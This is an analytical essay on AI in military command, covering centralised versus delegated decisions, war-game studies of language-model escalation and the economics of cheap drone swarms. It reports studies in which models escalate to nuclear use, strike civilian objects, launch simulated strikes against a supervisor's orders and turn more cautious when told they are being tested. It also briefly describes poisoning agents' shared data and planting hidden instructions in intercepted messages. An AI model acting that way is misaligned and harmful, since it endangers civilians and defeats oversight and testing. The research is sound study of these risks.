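People disagree about whether AI will centralize military decisions or shift them to small units. Some expect a single headquarters to collect data from every sensor, use AI to interpret it and plan, and direct each unit in detail. Others expect AI to give every small unit the planning ability of a large staff, so that it hardly needs a headquarters.

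Burdette and his colleagues at RAND argue that mission command will survive even if thinking takes almost no effort, because headquarters would still lack knowledge that only the people on the scene have. An invented example shows how much the case for mission command depends on communications. Suppose a unit deciding alone is right 70% of the time. Headquarters sees the whole battle and makes the right decision for the unit 90% of the time while the radio link works, but when the link is down, its last orders are out of date and are right only 40% of the time.

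| Who decides | Link never down | Down 20% of the time | Down 40% | Down 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always headquarters | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Always the unit | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Headquarters while the link works, otherwise the unit | 90% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

If a unit deciding for itself succeeds 70% of the time, always obeying headquarters works better only if the link to headquarters is down less than 40% of the time. If AI raises the unit's own success rate to 85%, that threshold drops to 10%. Better reasoning helps a unit that can see a bridge has fallen, but it can't do much for orders written before the bridge fell. The enemy can also affect how often the link fails, and has a strong reason to jam it if the army can't act without headquarters.

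RAND's argument is less persuasive when communications are good. If two brigades both want the last ten missiles, headquarters can compare their needs, while each brigade knows only its own. With a reliable link and plenty of sensors, much of the knowledge that used to stay at the front can reach headquarters within seconds. AI can process more of it than any human staff, so centralised control would then work better than it ever has.

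Even with a good link, headquarters doesn't receive everything. If 1,000 drones each send video at two megabits a second, headquarters needs two gigabits a second to receive it. The drones could instead send short reports of what they recognise, but headquarters would then get only the information that software at the front had selected. Soldiers also leave out things they don't realise are important or don't want to admit, such as how tired they are.

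The option in the third row of the table works best when the link sometimes fails, and it is close to what mission command already requires. The unit must know the aim before it loses contact, and it must be able to plan without headquarters. Units in a force that runs everything from the centre in peacetime will get little practice at planning on their own.

CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education* describes a single, constantly updated AI model that advises every level from the squad upwards. Commanders could still make decisions locally while drawing on the same knowledge. Two brigades with the same model and aim might be able to guess each other's moves after losing contact, but an enemy with a copy of the model could try to guess them too.

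### Losing skill

Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that staffs using AI agents risk losing what they learn from the painful work of planning. An officer who works out by hand that a plan is short of shells remembers the shortage when the plan goes wrong. The smaller staffs they describe would also train fewer people. Cutting a staff from 300 to 30 would leave only 30 people gaining experience of a headquarters, and the next generation of commanders would have to come from that smaller group.

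The Relational design depends most on the few officers able to choose among the agents' plans. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that China could try to kill or blackmail these officers, and that an army might struggle to replace them.

Jensen, writing in The Conversation (2025), wants officers to learn how AI agents work and how to build them. Wilcox and Metcalf put more weight on working without them. They want planners to think about a problem before using AI, to encounter model failures in their own training, and to stop using AI whenever they no longer understand their own plan. An army could test whether its staff understand a plan by switching off the agents halfway through an exercise and asking the staff to explain the plan and change it.

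### Predictable plans and poisoned data

Even a good plan loses value if the enemy expects it. Suppose a model nearly always recommends defending the northern bridge. An enemy who has stolen the model, or built a similar one from the same published doctrine, can run it to predict the defense and then cross in the south. Jensen and Strohmeyer note that users can adjust a model's settings to make its plans vary more, but this also produces worse plans. A safer method is to have the software find several plans that are about equally good and let the commander choose among them in a way the enemy can't reproduce, such as rolling a die.

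An enemy can also corrupt what the agents read. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to attack data because AI makes it more valuable. Before a war, a spy might plant a false engineering report that the northern bridge can't bear tanks. If every agent draws on the same library, every plan will leave that bridge lightly guarded, and the agreement will look like confirmation. During a war, the enemy could add false sightings to the live data, or hide instructions to the agents in messages it expects them to intercept.

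Jensen and Strohmeyer want records that trace how agents reached each recommendation, so that people can check the recommendations. Such a record would lead an officer back to the engineering report, but the officer would need evidence from outside the library, such as a visit by another engineer, to show that the report was false.

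## Would AI advisers make wars more likely to escalate?

Bad advice in a crisis between nuclear powers can start a war or make one far worse. Escalation is an increase in the scale or violence of a conflict, and AI could contribute to it in three ways. Software that advises leaders could favour using force. Faster planning and faster weapons could leave no time for diplomacy. Automated forces on opposing sides could react to each other before anyone intervened. Researchers know most about AI advice, because they can test it by having language models play war games.

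### The early games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented countries. In each simulation, one model played all eight for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. They ran each of five models ten times per scenario, across three scenarios, and scored every action for escalation, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike.

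No model's average score fell significantly over the 14 turns in any scenario. GPT-3.5's rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario that began without a conflict. (The paper calls this a rise of 256%, but it is 156%.) GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly 0.1–0.2% of their actions. The rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Such training therefore probably makes a large difference. All five models are now long out of date.

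*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis near Taiwan. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games. Halfway through the game, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was also the model most likely to fire at Chinese vessels, so the number of matches is a poor measure of how dangerous a model's advice would be.

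All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so the comparison doesn't show that models are simply more warlike. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices, which is a bad sign for using them to simulate a particular enemy leader.

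The choice of targets can also escalate a war once fighting has begun. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. On average, Llama chose 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall did not compare the models with officers, so the results could help a buyer choose between models but not decide whether any of them is better than a human staff.

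### Nuclear crises with newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the affected player knew this had happened.

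Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That figure counts every action above a certain level, including threats such as a "Final Nuclear Warning", so the share of games with an actual nuclear attack may be lower. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents that the game imposed after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent stepped back only 25% of the time. No player chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing.

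GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a fixed final turn. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and its highest action was typically a nuclear alert or similar. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its highest action was typically more severe than threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The scripts also encouraged gambling. Some included the words "this opportunity may not come again", and people given the same script might have gambled too.

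Most newer models seem to share some of these tendencies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not remove the risk and models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from CSIS and Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a test that is closer to giving advice. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every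 model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the wording did. Models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. The difference may be bias, or it may reflect real differences in what those governments have said they would do.

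Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and the results look far apart. Part of the gap arises because a small risk per decision adds up over a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one nuclear attack. A low rate per answer is not very reassuring if a government asks for advice every few hours throughout a long crisis.

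### Can users make the advice calmer?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) think the alarm is premature. They ran a simpler version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and changed how they used it. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to write down ways to calm the situation before it acted cut the score by 57%, to 2.76. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

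These measures are useful and easy to apply, but Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, with ten runs per change. Their score also doesn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave away everything would score very well. A low temperature makes a model favour its most likely answer, which isn't always the mildest. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and recommended nuclear use most often.

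Other models were much less consistent. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

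A safety test can accidentally make a model calmer if its wording tells the model it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model's score dropped. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 afterward. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and partly because they gave more weight to civilian casualties.

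Chupilkin stresses that this does not prove deception. But it means an army can't assume a model will be as cautious in a headquarters as it was in a test whose purpose was stated. The army would have to test the model with the instructions, documents and tools its staff will actually use, and repeat each question many times.

### Does a game predict advice to a real commander?

Models can respond differently to a game than to a direct question. Several models tested in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to say whether a country should launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The games may therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend a strike to a president who asked it directly. They are a better guide to how models would behave in staff work, because military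 staffs routinely test their plans in war games.

Tests with a fixed list of answers also leave out much of what real advisers suggest, such as a private message or a conditional offer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives they proposed, however, resembled an option already on the list.

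A game's results also depend on its referee. In Rivera's game, a separate language model described the consequences of each turn. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI referees rule repeatedly on the same 378 moves with the same dice rolls. When referees adjusted a rulebook's odds, 3–6% of outcomes changed from one run to the next. When they set the odds themselves, 14–16% changed. The exercise wasn't about war and the paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, but a war game refereed by a language model could have the same problem.

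The largest gap in this evidence is how much a model's recommendation would change a commander's decision. Suppose commanders would use force in 10% of crises on their own, and a model recommends it in 30%. If they adopt the model's answer one time in five and otherwise decide as before, they will use force in 14% of crises. If they adopt it four times in five, they will use force in 26%. The Israeli personnel who were less willing to approve strikes proposed by software might be closer to the first case, and an exhausted staff in the third week of a war closer to the second. None of these studies gave the same crisis to teams of officers with and without an AI adviser, which could measure the effect.

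### Less time to talk

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings. They had time to deliberate partly because neither side expected a decisive attack within the hour. If both sides could plan and launch a large strike in minutes, each might feel it had to attack first, even if neither wanted war.

When software cuts the preparation of a plan from 16 hours to seven, leaders can spend the other nine on negotiations, so faster staff work doesn't have to lead to escalation. Whether they negotiate depends on what they expect the enemy to do in that time. The danger is greatest when a force is powerful if it strikes first but easy to destroy on the ground, because its owner then has the most to lose by waiting.

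### Flash wars

Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* warns of a "flash war", in which machines on opposing sides escalate faster than people can follow. Suppose two navies keep armed drone boats in the same strait, and each side's software responds to an attack by firing 1.5 times as many shots as it received. If a sensor error causes one boat to fire ten shots, the tenth reply will be nearly 600 shots. At six seconds per reply, this takes a minute. If an officer needed half an hour to approve each reply, it would take five hours, which would give the two governments time to telephone each other.

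If the software instead fired back 0.8 times as many shots as it received, the tenth reply would be a single shot. Whether the shooting grows depends on the rule for replying, and people can step in only if the exchange is slow enough. Each navy can therefore reduce the danger on its own, for example by letting its boats shoot down incoming weapons but requiring an officer's approval to attack the launcher.

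The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 600 points in five minutes and then regained most of the loss within 20 minutes. American regulators traced the crash to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to the volume of trading. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, in a loop much like the one between the two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs. Economists have since disputed how much the first program's selling contributed to the crash.

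The analogy with the futures market fails in several places, and some of the differences make war look more dangerous. The exchange stopped the market's fall by pausing trading for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can pause both sides of a battle or undo a sinking. Other differences make war look less dangerous. A program can sell a contract in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, while a drone boat has to travel and soon runs out of ammunition. A local clash also doesn't commit either government to a wider war, since both can call it an accident.

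Nobody has documented a flash war. The nearest evidence comes from war games with human players. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a game set in the Pacific. This was a single game in which people imagined how future machines would behave, so it is better evidence that such escalation is plausible than of how likely it is.

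### Losing machines instead of people

Replacing crews with machines may also make restraint easier, because a government that loses a drone has no deaths to avenge. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave national security professionals a crisis in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and they escalated less after losing the drone. His survey experiments supported the result.

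In June 2019, for example, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, because an estimated 150 deaths would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American plane nearby. Both men had reasons to present themselves as restrained, but the United States did hold back its strike.

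Drones may also cause more incidents than crewed aircraft, because a government may send them where it would never risk a pilot, and its enemy may shoot at them more freely. Suppose an incident involving a crewed aircraft has a 5% chance of starting a larger fight and one involving a drone has a 1% chance. Drones then reduce the danger only if they cause fewer than five times as many incidents. Lin-Greenberg's experiment can't show whether they do, because its scenario began after the aircraft was lost. The lower risk per incident also disappears when the drone kills someone.

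### Human control over nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. Governments can make this promise easily because none wants to lose control of its own arsenal, but having made it, they would find it harder to justify handing a launch decision to software later.

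Other governments can't check whether a state is keeping the promise. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors under a Cold War treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons it emitted. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure what an AI system will do or how much a leader relies on it.

The pledges to keep humans in control also cover only the decision, not the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. A modern system might combine the same false signal with intercepted messages and troop movements, and give its operator a persuasive explanation of why the attack was real. A person who ordered retaliation on that basis would still be in control,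 as the pledges require.

Such systems are likely to move closer to nuclear decisions. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear command and communications is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces through one AI-assisted network. The pledges don't cover conventional weapons either, although these can threaten the survival of nuclear forces. An autonomous drone sent to attack air-defence radars could destroy a radar that the defending country also relies on to detect a nuclear attack, without breaking any of the seven pledges.

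## Would many cheap autonomous systems beat a few expensive ones?

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir that cost far more than the drones. Using cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers, known as precise mass, makes such attacks affordable and has revived an old argument for building forces around quantity. The argument rests partly on equations that a British engineer published in 1914, which may not describe air combat very well.

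### Why numbers look attractive again

ScienceBlog credits the term "precise mass" to political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argues that a cheap one-way drone can now deliver accuracy that used to require an expensive cruise missile. Cheaper electronics explain most of the change. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, US Army colonel Davis (2025) calculates that a GPS receiver costs 0.13% of what it did in 1980. Davis expects far more drones, because people find new uses for a technology as its price falls.

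Burdette and his colleagues at RAND apply the idea to fighter aircraft. If software can fly the aircraft, nobody has to train pilots for years or build a cockpit with an ejection seat and life support. An air force could also store the aircraft for years and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would, so the price of 300 J-20s would buy 1,410 drones.

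The RAND team looked at Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, to judge how much quality could offset those numbers. It was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, which the team thinks is probably the largest advantage anyone can expect against a capable enemy. ScienceBlog illustrates the argument with 300 jets, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, against 950 cheaper drones. The drones win, and at RAND's price ratio they would cost about a third less than the jets.

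### Lanchester's two laws

Frederick Lanchester, the engineer, supposed that everyone in a battle can aim at any enemy and moves on to a new target after each kill. Let J be the number of jets and D the number of drones. If each drone destroys k jets a minute and each jet destroys 9k drones, then:

dJ/dt = −kD and dD/dt = −9kJ

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives 9J dJ = D dD. Integrating both sides gives the square law, which is that 9J² − D² stays constant throughout the battle. At the start, 9 × 300² is 810,000 and 950² is 902,500, so the drones are ahead by 92,500. When the last jet is destroyed, D² must equal 92,500, which leaves about 304 drones.

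The first minute shows why numbers matter so much. If k is 0.01, the drones destroy 9.5 jets and the jets destroy 27 drones. The jets destroy almost three drones for each jet lost, but they lose 3.2% of their force while the drones lose only 2.8%. The jets' firepower therefore shrinks faster than the drones', and the difference grows every minute.

ScienceBlog overstates the result when it writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time". With 900 drones the battle is a draw, and if each jet were 11 times as lethal as a drone, the jets would beat 950 drones and have 89 left. The equations also leave out chance.

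Lanchester's linear law describes battles in which having more units doesn't improve a side's ratio of kills to losses. It applies to a series of duels, where the larger side's spare fighters have to wait their turn. It also applies to unaimed fire into an area, because a larger force fires more shots but also gives the enemy more targets to hit. Under this law, 9J − D stays constant, so the jets lose one aircraft for every nine drones they destroy. They lose about 106 jets in destroying 950 drones, and 194 survive.

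ScienceBlog describes its jets as able to kill nine enemy aircraft for every one they lose. Taken literally, that is a fixed exchange rate, so the linear law applies and the jets win.

| Battle | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 300 jets, nine times as lethal, against 950 drones | Drones win, 304 left | Jets win, 194 left |
| The same, but the drones arrive in two equal waves | Jets win, 200 left | Jets win, 194 left |
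| 300 jets, nine times as lethal, against 1,410 drones (equal cost) | Drones win, 1,085 left | Jets win, 143 left |
| 300 jets, four times as lethal, against 1,410 drones (equal cost) | Drones win, 1,276 left | Drones win, 210 left |

### Does air combat follow the square law?

In *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, Horwood, MacKay and Price conclude from historical records that air combat does not follow the square law. They looked at the casualty exchange ratio, one side's losses divided by the other's. Under the square law, this ratio should improve in proportion to a force's numerical advantage, whereas under the linear law it should stay about the same.

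In the Battle of Britain, the ratio of forces explained less than 5% of the daily variation in the exchange ratio. The Pacific air war gave similar results, and monthly figures from Korea didn't support the square law either. Only totals for whole campaigns of the Second World War supported it. Those totals combine many fights, and the quality of the aircraft and crews varied between campaigns along with their numbers.

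Horwood and colleagues also estimated an exponent for each side, the power to which its numbers must be raised to give its fighting strength. An exponent of two corresponds to the square law and one to the linear law. They found 1.3 for the attacking Luftwaffe and 0.8 for the defending RAF in the Battle of Britain, and 1.3 for the Americans and 0.9 for the Japanese in the Pacific. Attackers gained a little from massing their aircraft, while defenders gained nothing. The true difference is probably larger, because combining many fights into one daily figure pushes both exponents towards one.

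Their best data come from individual encounters over Vietnam between 1965 and 1967, 82 involving American F-4 fighters and 157 involving F-105 fighter-bombers. American losses didn't depend significantly on how many aircraft either side flew. North Vietnamese losses to the F-4s rose with the number of aircraft on each side, so North Vietnam did better to send up a few at a time. This can work for a defender, which only has to spoil the attack. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine pilots often dropped their bombs early and turned back after only detecting a pair of British Sea Harriers.

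The same work shows how combatants' claims could mislead studies of drone warfare. Using the number of German aircraft that RAF pilots said they had shot down, instead of actual German losses, flipped the exponents to 1.5 for the RAF and 0.8 for the Luftwaffe. Pilots had exaggerated most on the busiest days.

### What is left of RAND's conclusion?

If both sides had the same exponent, 950 drones would need an exponent above 1.9 to beat the 300 jets. With equal spending and 1,410 drones, 1.4 would be enough. The highest historical estimate is 1.3, though the comparison is rough because the two sides' exponents differed in the real battles. An attacking drone force might reach 1.4 if the historical estimate is too low, but 1.9 is unlikely.

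On the other hand, pilots in 1940 searched the sky by eye and had to get close enough to use guns. Drones that share what they see and carry long-range missiles could concentrate their fire on one jet after another, which is much closer to what Lanchester assumed. Nobody has fought a large battle between uncrewed and crewed fighters, so we can't check whether drones would fight this way in practice.

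Davis points out that Lanchester's equations assume a continuous stream of fire, while missiles and attack drones arrive in salvos that a defender can shoot down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, wrote separate equations for this, which subtract the missiles a defender can stop from the number fired. If a group of ships can stop 40 missiles, a salvo of 40 achieves nothing and a salvo of 60 lands 20 hits. Near that threshold, numbers and firing first both matter a great deal. A weak but well-dispersed force can destroy a stronger one before the stronger force can fire back. But the jets could just as well be the side that fires first. If they could see and shoot farther, and each carried four missiles that hit 75% of the time, they could destroy 900 of the 950 drones before the drones came within range.

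RAND's argument about cost holds up better than the square-law example. Under the linear law, drones beat a force of jets with the same total cost whenever the jets' advantage in lethality is smaller than their disadvantage in price. The Me 262's lethality advantage of nine is greater than the price disadvantage of 4.7, so it would be worth paying for. But RAND treats nine as close to the maximum, and if the advantage is only four, the drones win under both laws.

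Numbers also matter over a whole campaign, even when they bring no advantage in a single fight. In the first half of 1944, the outnumbered Luftwaffe destroyed 2,216 enemy aircraft by day over Germany and lost 2,010 of its own. Germany lost the air war despite these nearly even losses. American combat sorties in Europe rose 11-fold between 1943 and 1944, while Germany ran short of fuel and of pilots for the aircraft its factories were still building. An air force that didn't need pilots would have avoided the pilot shortage. This argument supports RAND's position better than the square law does, because it depends only on replacing losses faster than the enemy can.

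### Getting the drones to the fight

The equations assume that all 950 drones are already at the battle. A drone that flies farther needs more fuel and a bigger airframe to hold it, which add weight and cost. Iran's Shahed-136 flies about 1,200 miles, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran's Drones Cost a Fraction of the U.S. Weapons Shooting Them Down*. That is far enough to reach much of the Middle East from Iran, but not to reach Taiwan from Guam, which is nearly 1,700 miles away.

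Payload is another limit. Davis notes that few drones could lift a 155 mm artillery shell, let alone match its force. A thousand small warheads can wreck trucks and radar dishes, but they won't collapse a deep bunker, which one heavy bomb might.

Launching so many aircraft together is also difficult. If drones can take off from a runway at a rate of one a minute, launching 950 takes nearly 16 hours. The table shows that if they arrive in two waves, the jets win with 200 left, even under the square law, because they never face the whole force at once. Smaller drones avoid this problem. A Shahed, for example, can take off from the back of a truck.

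Expensive aircraft depend on bases too, and spend most of their time parked there, where their speed and range don't protect them. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries near Russian bomber bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

A drone force also needs more people than its lack of pilots suggests. Davis cites the researcher Jack Watling, who found that automation does not make land forces leaner, because drones still need people to maintain them, load their weapons and update their software.

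Expendable drones cost less to buy, but an earlier RAND comparison found that reusable ones were much better value if a conflict required more than a few sorties. If a reusable drone costs five times as much as an expendable one, it is the better buy as long as the enemy shoots down fewer than one in five on each sortie, leaving aside the cost of recovery and servicing. RAND favoured expendable drones only where their owner would rarely use them, losses would stay high for a long time, or recovery would be expensive.

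### Why cheap designs grow expensive

The price advantage may also shrink. Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official, found in 1979 that the cost of a new American fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910, or about 12% a year. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* cites his prediction that by 2054 the entire defence budget would buy one aircraft. If the drone's price rose 12% a year and the J-20's stayed the same, RAND's 4.7-fold gap would close in a little over 13 years, though in practice both prices would probably rise.

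Each upgrade that makes a drone more expensive usually has a good reason behind it. Users want a drone that flies farther, then a better sensor, then a radio that is harder to jam. Each improvement makes the drone more useful, but also makes its owner less willing to lose it. Horwood and colleagues warned that an uncrewed aircraft designed to match a crewed one could end up costing nearly as much. RAND likewise urges the Pentagon not to fit every drone with the best available equipment.

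### What the wars in Ukraine and Iran have cost

In Ukraine, the clearest comparison is between FPV drones and the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. Davis calculates that one Javelin costs as much as more than 130 FPVs, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 successful strikes. This comparison assumes that an FPV hit does as much damage as a Javelin hit. If destroying a tank took five FPV hits, the same money would still destroy between two and three tanks, more than one Javelin could. The drone also flies over four times as far as the missile, and its operator can stay hidden. Davis cites a report that FPVs caused half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks. People flew most drones in Ukraine when Scharre visited in 2024, so this is mainly evidence for cheap, accurate weapons, and much less for autonomy.

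The war with Iran tested the cost of defending against cheap drones. A Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, 80 to 200 times as much, according to El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone*. Supply was as serious a problem as price. Iran fired more than 2,000 one-way drones in the first days of the war, but Lockheed Martin had delivered only 620 PAC-3 interceptors for Patriot batteries in all of 2025, a record year. Firing one interceptor at each of those drones would have used more than three years of production at that rate.

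Gulf states fired hundreds of Patriots at drones, but CSIS estimates that American forces fired few, if any, and used air-to-air missiles costing up to $1 million instead. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) reported in late July that the American stockpile had fallen by about 65%, according to a think tank. If both estimates are right, Iran's ballistic missiles probably depleted that stockpile more than its cheap drones did.

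The Coyote, a small American interceptor, is a cheaper defence at about $126,500. Hindustan Times' *$20,000 drones vs $4 million air-defense* reports that fighter jets also shot down drones with guided rockets. Excluding the cost of the flight, each rocket costs $20,000 to $30,000, about the price of a Shahed. The cost ratio therefore depends heavily on which defences are within reach when the drones arrive.

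Some comparisons exaggerate the problem. Davis compares the US Navy's SM-3 interceptor, at over $15 million, with Houthi drones worth $20,000 or less. But the SM-3 is designed to hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of stopping a drone. Comparing interceptor and drone prices also leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. Spending $4 million on an interceptor to save a $300 million radar is reasonable, provided the defender has another interceptor for the next drone.

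The attacker also pays for the drones that don't get through. The United Arab Emirates reported interception rates above 90%, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran's missile math*. If nine out of ten drones fail and each costs $35,000, the attacker spends $350,000 for each one that arrives, which is still cheap for a weapon with that range. A report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA) found that Iran's cheapest weapons were causing the most disruption and using up expensive interceptors, according to Fox News' *More than 90% of Iranian missiles intercepted*.

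The Pentagon put the cost of the war up to 16 October at $47.1 billion, including about $29 billion to replace munitions and $6.1 billion for lost equipment. The $6.1 billion covers equipment of every kind, so it doesn't show how many expensive aircraft were lost to cheap weapons. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost up to 1 August at $38.1 billion, about a third of it for interceptors.

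Expensive aircraft also attacked the drones at their source. After the United States struck more than 9,000 targets, including missile launchers, the White House said that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by roughly 90%. That figure comes from one of the combatants, and Iran may have been saving weapons, but destroying a launcher on the ground is cheaper than intercepting everything it would have fired.

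### How long does an advantage last?

In Ukraine, a new drone or a new way of jamming often works for less than 12 weeks before the other side adapts, according to Davis. Jamming, for example, led to fibre-optic drones and to relay drones that repeat the pilot's signal closer to the target. Troops now carry pocket detectors that beep when a drone approaches, and both armies use drones to ram other drones.

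Adapting drones quickly can add as many hits as producing more of them. Suppose a new drone hits its target half the time at first, and its hit rate falls steadily to 10% over 12 weeks and then stays there. An army that introduced an improved version every 12 weeks would average 30%. One that did so every six weeks would average 40%, a third more hits from the same number of drones. An army that bought a year's supply of one version would average about 15%.

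This complicates RAND's idea of storing drones like missiles. A drone that spends three years in a warehouse could be 13 rounds of adaptation out of date. An air force could still store the airframes and engines and install the radios and software shortly before use, but it would need designs that allow this and factories that can keep changing them. Cheap drones at least make frequent changes affordable.

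Lasers could also reduce the price advantage of cheap drones. Each shot costs very little, so reliable lasers would make a swarm of Shaheds far less useful. Davis is sceptical because lasers have been "a couple years away" for more than a decade. They still need so much power that they work only from fixed sites or large ships.

### Evolution or revolution?

CNAS argued in 2024 that drones were bringing evolutionary change to the war in Ukraine, since both sides had them and neither had gained a decisive advantage. Davis thinks this understates the change. A commander still has to mass forces to take a position, but on a battlefield full of cheap drones, troops who gather in one place attract attacks. They have to spread out, come together briefly to attack, and scatter again.

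Later evidence supports Davis's view of how armies have to move and CNAS's view of who wins. Cheap drones have destroyed many tanks without giving either army in Ukraine a decisive breakthrough, and Iran's drones didn't stop the United States from hitting 13,000 targets. The two views are also closer than they sound, because Davis doesn't expect drones to replace tanks, artillery or people, and thinks they work best alongside artillery.

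### Which missions favour numbers?

Large numbers of cheap systems are most useful against targets that are exposed, fragile and within reach, such as supply trucks, fuel tanks, radars and parked aircraft. They also suit scouting and decoy work, where the owner can accept heavy losses. Cheap drones are usually the better choice for exhausting the enemy's interceptors too, because even the drones that are shot down use some up.

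Expensive, high-quality weapons are worth paying for when the target is deeply buried or very far away, or when the attacker will get only one chance. They are also hard to do without in missile defence, because an interceptor that can hit a ballistic missile needs speed and sensors that nobody has yet made cheap.

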